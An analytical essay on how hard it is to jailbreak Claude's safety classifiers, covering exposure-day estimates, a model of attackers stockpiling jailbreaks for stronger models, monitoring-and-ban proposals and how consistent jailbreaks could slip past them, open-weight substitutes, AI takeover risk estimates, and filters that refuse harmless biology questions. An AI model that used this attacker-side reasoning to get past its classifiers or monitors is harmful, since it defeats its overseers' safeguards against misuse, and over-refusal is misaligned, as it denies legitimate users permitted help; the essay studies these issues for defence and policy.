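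Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity researcher had got past Claude Fable 5's filters within two days and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. Anthropic later classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far as minor, meaning they unlocked only requests the company had blocked as a precaution. Both accounts could be accurate, since a filter with a wide safety margin also blocks many harmless requests. But outsiders can't easily check whether a given answer was harmful or had only been blocked as a precaution.

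Independent checks may also be getting rarer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute. If that continues, the public will have to rely more on Anthropic's word about how much effort it takes to bypass its newest classifiers.

### What a jailbreak does to the model's answers

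Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another.

The drop is larger than it looks, because guessing alone would get 25% of these four-option multiple-choice questions right. Claude normally beat guessing by 49 points. The first jailbreak cut that lead to 7 points, a loss of about 85%, and the second cut it by about half. Losses this large are a serious handicap for a novice, who can't check the answers.

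However, this protection weakens if attackers find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's performance. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues worry about the gap between the two results because it suggests that attackers can find such jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks that gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to OpenAI's documentation, as relayed by Penligent, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking tests intact.

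Capability loss therefore protects against clumsy jailbreaks but does little against good ones. It also matters less as models improve, because a much stronger model that loses a third of its ability to a jailbreak may still be more capable than an older model that has lost none.

### One person finds it, many can use it

The institute ran its automated attack on special accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. It says so many blocked requests would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers used nearly as many queries as all of Anthropic's paid testers together had sent to the older design. A filter that looks at one exchange at a time can miss the pattern, so the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious activity across many exchanges.

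This kind of monitoring makes searching for a jailbreak riskier, but it helps much less once somebody has one. Using a finished jailbreak may take only a few queries, and these may look like ordinary traffic if the classifiers don't flag them.

The figures in hours and dollars all measure what it takes to discover a jailbreak, which only the first person has to do. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, that works out to about 25 seconds each. A novice who could never have found it might be able to paste it in. Anthropic makes the same distinction in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026. The scale has one score for how easy a technique is to obtain and another for how little effort and skill it takes to use once an attacker has it. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work can get the lowest score for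 ease of obtaining and the highest for ease of use.

However, a jailbreak that attackers share widely is likely to reach the outside firms that Anthropic pays to watch for jailbreaks. An attacker who keeps it private can use it for longer, but then the thousand other users don't get it.

### Counting exposed days

One way to combine these points is to count the days in a year on which somebody has a working universal jailbreak. If the periods don't overlap, the total is the number of jailbreaks found multiplied by the average number of days until Anthropic fixes each one. Each period starts when the first attacker has the jailbreak, which may be long before Anthropic learns of it.

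If attackers find four jailbreaks a year and each lasts 14 days, the model is exposed for 4 × 14 = 56 days, or 15% of the year. That is within Anthropic's 2025 forecast that public jailbreaks would leave a model exposed on one day in every five to ten, or less. If one of the four instead stays hidden for 180 days, the total rises to 3 × 14 + 180 = 222 days, or 61% of the year.

These numbers are invented, but they show that how long a jailbreak stays hidden can matter more than how many jailbreaks there are. To raise exposure from 56 days to 222 with ordinary jailbreaks alone, attackers would need to find about 16 a year, four times as many. Halving the time that the three ordinary jailbreaks work would cut exposure by 21 days, compared with 90 days for the hidden one. Anthropic's forecast for repair times covers only the work after detection, so a company could meet that forecast every time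 and still be exposed for most of the year.

The count of exposed days doesn't reflect how many people could use the jailbreak on each day. Anyone who can search the web can find a public jailbreak, while a hidden one may be available to only a single group. Anthropic worries mainly about novices who find jailbreaks online, and for that risk 56 public days could easily be worse than 180 private ones. If the concern is a skilled group that does its own research, the private days are the ones that matter.

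The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on what it unlocks, as the Fable 5 episode showed. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify some software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls on June 12, three days after launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone and trained a new classifier while it was down. The public was exposed for about three days, compared with about three weeks if the model had stayed online. But Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so even three weeks would probably have given attackers very little. A company also can't shut down its main product every time someone reports a jailbreak.

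### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The worst case in this calculation is a jailbreak that nobody has seen. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that people with strong jailbreaks may be deliberately holding them back. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, so if a much more capable model is coming, the attacker might get more out of the jailbreak by waiting.

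The essay offers a toy model of this choice. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which there is an even chance that it no longer works. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and suppose that each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker. Someone who waits Δ months can then expect a value of

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

where using the jailbreak today is worth 1. The first factor is the chance that it still works and the second is how much more the newer model can do. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

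The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research group METR of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. The table below applies the formula to several half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
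| 5 years | Almost 7 years | 7.8 |

If jailbreaks have a half-life under about three months, waiting doesn't help, and at six months it helps only a little. The essay compares jailbreaks to secret software vulnerabilities, which it says survive for a median of about five years, but Anthropic's classifiers change much faster. The company tested four designs on three Claude models in its 2026 paper alone. A jailbreak might survive some of those changes. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the half-life of jailbreaks against these classifiers, which nobody has published.

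The assumption about value is also doubtful for weapons. A criminal who sells stolen data can always make more money with a better model. Someone who wants help with a known chemical weapon needs only a model that is good enough. Anthropic already treats several of its models as capable of giving such help, so that person has little reason to wait for a better one. The essay's argument works better for cyberattacks and for new weapons that current models can't help design.

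The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, but it gives no examples. Even the possibility weakens some of Anthropic's evidence. Bounty programs and forum monitoring only pick up jailbreaks that people are willing to reveal, so a year with few reports could mean that the classifiers are strong or that attackers are saving their best jailbreaks. Anthropic also can't use rapid response to retrain on an attack that nobody has used. If attackers do save jailbreaks, Anthropic should change its classifiers substantially with each major model, even when it knows of no successful attack, because that shortens the half-life of saved jailbreaks and makes saving them less worthwhile.

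### Whether repairs can keep up with automated attacks

Judging by the record of past defenses, someone will probably break any given version of Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers can still be useful, because most people who might misuse Claude aren't experts, and a defense that takes days of expert work to beat will stop nearly all of them unless an expert shares the result. The dispute is therefore about whether defenses or attacks improve faster. The number of days Claude is exposed to a working jailbreak should shrink if the cost of defending and the time to repair fall faster than the cost of automated attacks, but it will grow if automated attacks improve faster.

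As a rough estimate of what losing that race would look like, suppose an attacker could rerun a $330 attack after every repair, and each repair took 14 days. Year-round access would take 26 runs and cost about $8,600. This assumes that the attack keeps working after each repair and that nobody bans the attacker, and both assumptions are generous to the attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built specific countermeasures to the UK AI Security Institute's method. But the institute describes it as a general method that better classifiers alone may not stop, so this may be one of the fundamental weaknesses that Anthropic expected to take weeks or months to repair.

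Defenders are automating as well. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers could let the company fix many weaknesses before attackers discover them. Anthropic can run such a system without risking a ban, and it can see the classifiers' scores, while an outsider sees only whether a request gets through. These are large advantages against jailbreaks that both sides are looking for, but they help less against a private jailbreak already in use. What matters then is how long the jailbreak goes unnoticed, and Anthropic's 2026 posts on Fable 5's safeguards give no average for that.

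## Whether blocking jailbreaks lowers the risk when other models and other measures exist

Someone who can't get past Claude's classifiers can download an open-weight model instead. Critics therefore argue that Anthropic's filters mostly inconvenience honest users, while anyone serious about causing harm uses a model without filters.

The technical part of this objection is solid. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of the usual protections fail once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but users can leave it off. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and people have already shared thousands of models altered this way. Nobody can monitor all the copies or take them back, so rapid response is impossible.

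A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one study, it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But a similar attempt on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, didn't work. Someone who has the missing material can also train the model on it later.

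### How far open-weight models trail

How much the objection matters depends on how good downloadable, or open-weight, models are. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

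The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a somewhat larger gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, almost as high as the 92.9% scored by Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Models can learn the answers to public tests in training, so estimates based on those tests may understate the gap.

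Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

Biology matters most for this argument, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months that gap is in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. The general scores are still worrying, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 and Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic released both Claude models with biology filters. If skill in biology keeps pace with general ability, people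 can now download a model about as capable in biology as the ones Anthropic thought it had to guard.

### How much risk a filter can remove

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Take all the people who would successfully misuse Claude if it had no filters. Let r be the share of them that the filters block, and let s be the share of blocked people who then succeed with another model. The people who still cause harm are the 1 − r who get through and the r × s who succeed elsewhere. The filters therefore remove this share of the risk:

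1 − (1 − r) − rs = r(1 − s)

| Share blocked (r) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 95% | 76% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 79% | 49.5% | 9.9% |

A filter that blocks 95% of misuse removes 76% of the risk if 20% of the people it blocks succeed elsewhere, but only 9.5% if 90% of them do. A mediocre filter on a model with no good substitute removes four times as much risk as an excellent filter on a model that people can easily replace.

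Nobody has measured s. It includes only people who succeed with the other model, so it is lower if that model makes more mistakes or if some people give up after a refusal. Needing powerful hardware probably doesn't lower s much, because outside companies host the large open-weight models and rent out access. s also depends on the weapon. For a known weapon, s rises permanently once an open-weight model is capable enough to help. For designing new weapons, the best closed models may keep an advantage, and s could stay low for as long as they do.

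### What a few months can buy

People who defend the filters can accept all this and reply that the filters protect the most capable models, which keeps each new dangerous ability out of most people's reach until open-weight models catch up. That currently takes about three to seven months, and the delay is valuable if somebody uses it to prepare.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one useful preparation. Suppliers check who their customers are and refuse to make dangerous sequences. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from AI that helps design new weapons. Screening also works whichever model the attacker used. If it stopped half of all attempts, it would remove half of the risk even at s = 0.9, where the 95% filter removes less than a tenth.

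But preparation is slow. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, names a bipartisan biosecurity bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026 as the period's most significant policy development. Even a bill that passes quickly takes longer than four months to change what suppliers do. The delay from defending any one model is therefore too short for new laws to take effect, but it can be long enough to fix known software vulnerabilities or warn the people most at risk.

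Scott Alexander is more relaxed about this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has caused some harm. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would come first and provoke a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledges that bioterrorism may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens in time.

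That worry is serious. If people attempted AI-assisted biological attacks at random times, averaging about one a year, the chance of seeing at least one in any four months would be 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, so we would usually get no warning before open-weight models caught up. A ban also couldn't recall models people had already downloaded.

### Vetting, monitoring and banning

Critics also disagree about how to control misuse of a company's own service. In 2023 Aidan O'Gara, another AI safety researcher, argued that making AI systems robust to attacks could help prevent catastrophic misuse. Greenblatt replied that companies could probably manage the danger without making their models more robust than they already were.

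His plan for biology starts by removing virology and related material from the main model's training data. Scientists who need that knowledge would have to prove their identity and pay more to use a separate model. Several different AI monitors would score every exchange, and human experts would check the most suspicious ones. Anyone they caught would lose access and be reported to the FBI. Attackers would find it hard to improve their methods because they would be banned before they learned how they had been detected.

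In Greenblatt's example, the company can check only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and just 5% of an attacker's queries fall into that group. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the company still has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one of the queries.

The chance of catching the attacker depends on the number of queries, and falls to 40% with ten. Greenblatt, like Anthropic, assumes that a novice needs help many times. The calculation also assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker. If a jailbreak reliably gets past the monitors as well as the model's own safeguards, making more queries adds little to the attacker's risk. Greenblatt hoped to prevent this by using several different monitors and giving attackers no feedback.

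O'Gara answered that the plan still relies on automated monitors, so it gets more expensive or less effective if attackers can fool them. He estimated that having people read every query from a subscriber who paid $20 a month and sent 300 queries would cost between $6.25 and $18.75 a month, at 15 seconds per query and wages of $5 to $15 an hour. Software that could reliably clear 99% of queries as safe would cut that cost by 99%. By the end, O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might be cheap and fairly effective, and Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably.

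Anthropic has since combined the two approaches, which makes sense because a filter can stop the first dangerous answer and monitoring over time can catch someone who gets past the filter. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack supports Greenblatt's point about feedback, since it took hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. But vetting and monitoring do nothing about open-weight models, so under the formula their benefit has the same limit.

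### When other risks seem larger

Greenblatt later wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models stayed closed and had good safeguards.

Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are even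 slightly competent.

He nevertheless thinks that releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because he worries more about AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Open-weight models let outside researchers study and modify capable systems, and show the public what AI can do. Lowering the expected death toll from 20% to 19.9% of the world's 8 billion people would save 8 million lives in expectation, which equals 80 years of deaths from open-weight models at the rate he estimates.

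This comparison makes almost any harm from releases look small, so the conclusion depends on whether releases reduce the risk of takeover. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, and Greenblatt agreed that further releases might not matter. He doesn't campaign for such releases, and he expects them to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate on their own.

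Greenblatt's view of jailbreak defenses is similar. He thinks they are probably worth having by ordinary standards, if the company also gives researchers access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But he expects some restrictions aimed at jailbreaks to reduce harm now while increasing the long-term risk. People who think AI takeover is unlikely have much less reason to accept more harm now in exchange for lower long-term risk. Greenblatt wrote that the deaths from open-weight models probably wouldn't be worth accepting if he expected the world to handle future AI risks reasonably well.

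### Whether the models really help novices

All these arguments assume that AI can help a novice make a weapon. By early 2025, models did better than most experts on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice also has to do the laboratory work.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

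The models made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, but that difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

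So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are still evidence against a very large effect from those models, at least for people with four hours of training in how to use them.

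Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the study had only 57 participants, and it tested their answers to hard questions rather than their ability to handle cells. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That isn't a test of Anthropic's classifiers, because Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

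Many people explain the gap between the two studies by "tacit knowledge", practical skill learned by doing. Consistent with this explanation, participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND have since reanalyzed the trial's conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, the same trial with today's models could have quite different results. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

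Anthropic's studies suggest that AI helps people more when they already have training. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs who used AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans for dangerous biological work, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which the best open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability, so its results offer little reassurance about today's closed or open-weight models. A similar trial with 2026 models of both kinds would show how much a novice loses by switching to an open-weight model, and would provide the first real evidence about s for biology.

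### What blocking costs legitimate users

Filters also hinder people who do nothing wrong. Alexander complained that Claude Fable "seizes up" when someone asks it a biology question, though he added that it had become somewhat more graceful. NTI reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that use biological tools. It also warns that restricted access can leave outsiders with a worse understanding of what the models can do.

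When s in the formula rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the benefit of a 95% filter falls by a factor of eight, but the filter refuses just as many legitimate biologists as before. Anthropic should therefore loosen its filters on topics where open-weight models already give equally good help, and keep them strict where Claude is clearly ahead. In August, it decided to allow many more biology questions while still blocking virology and toxicology. That decision fits this approach if Claude's lead is largest in those two fields, which nobody outside the company can check.

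The right balance may differ between fields. Greenblatt suggested in 2023 that limiting harmful queries to about 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage from AI-assisted crime below $100 million, whereas a few hundred queries could be enough for a biological catastrophe. That would justify much looser filters for cybersecurity than for biology. The argument is weaker now that an AI agent can work for hours on a single instruction.

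Vetted organizations can avoid much of the problem by using Mythos, which has looser safeguards. This doesn't much help a student or an independent security researcher who can't get access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many applicants it turns away or how long approval takes.

People who can't get help from Claude can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. If Claude's filters push many defenders toward open-weight models, those defenders will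 usually have tools several months behind the best ones.
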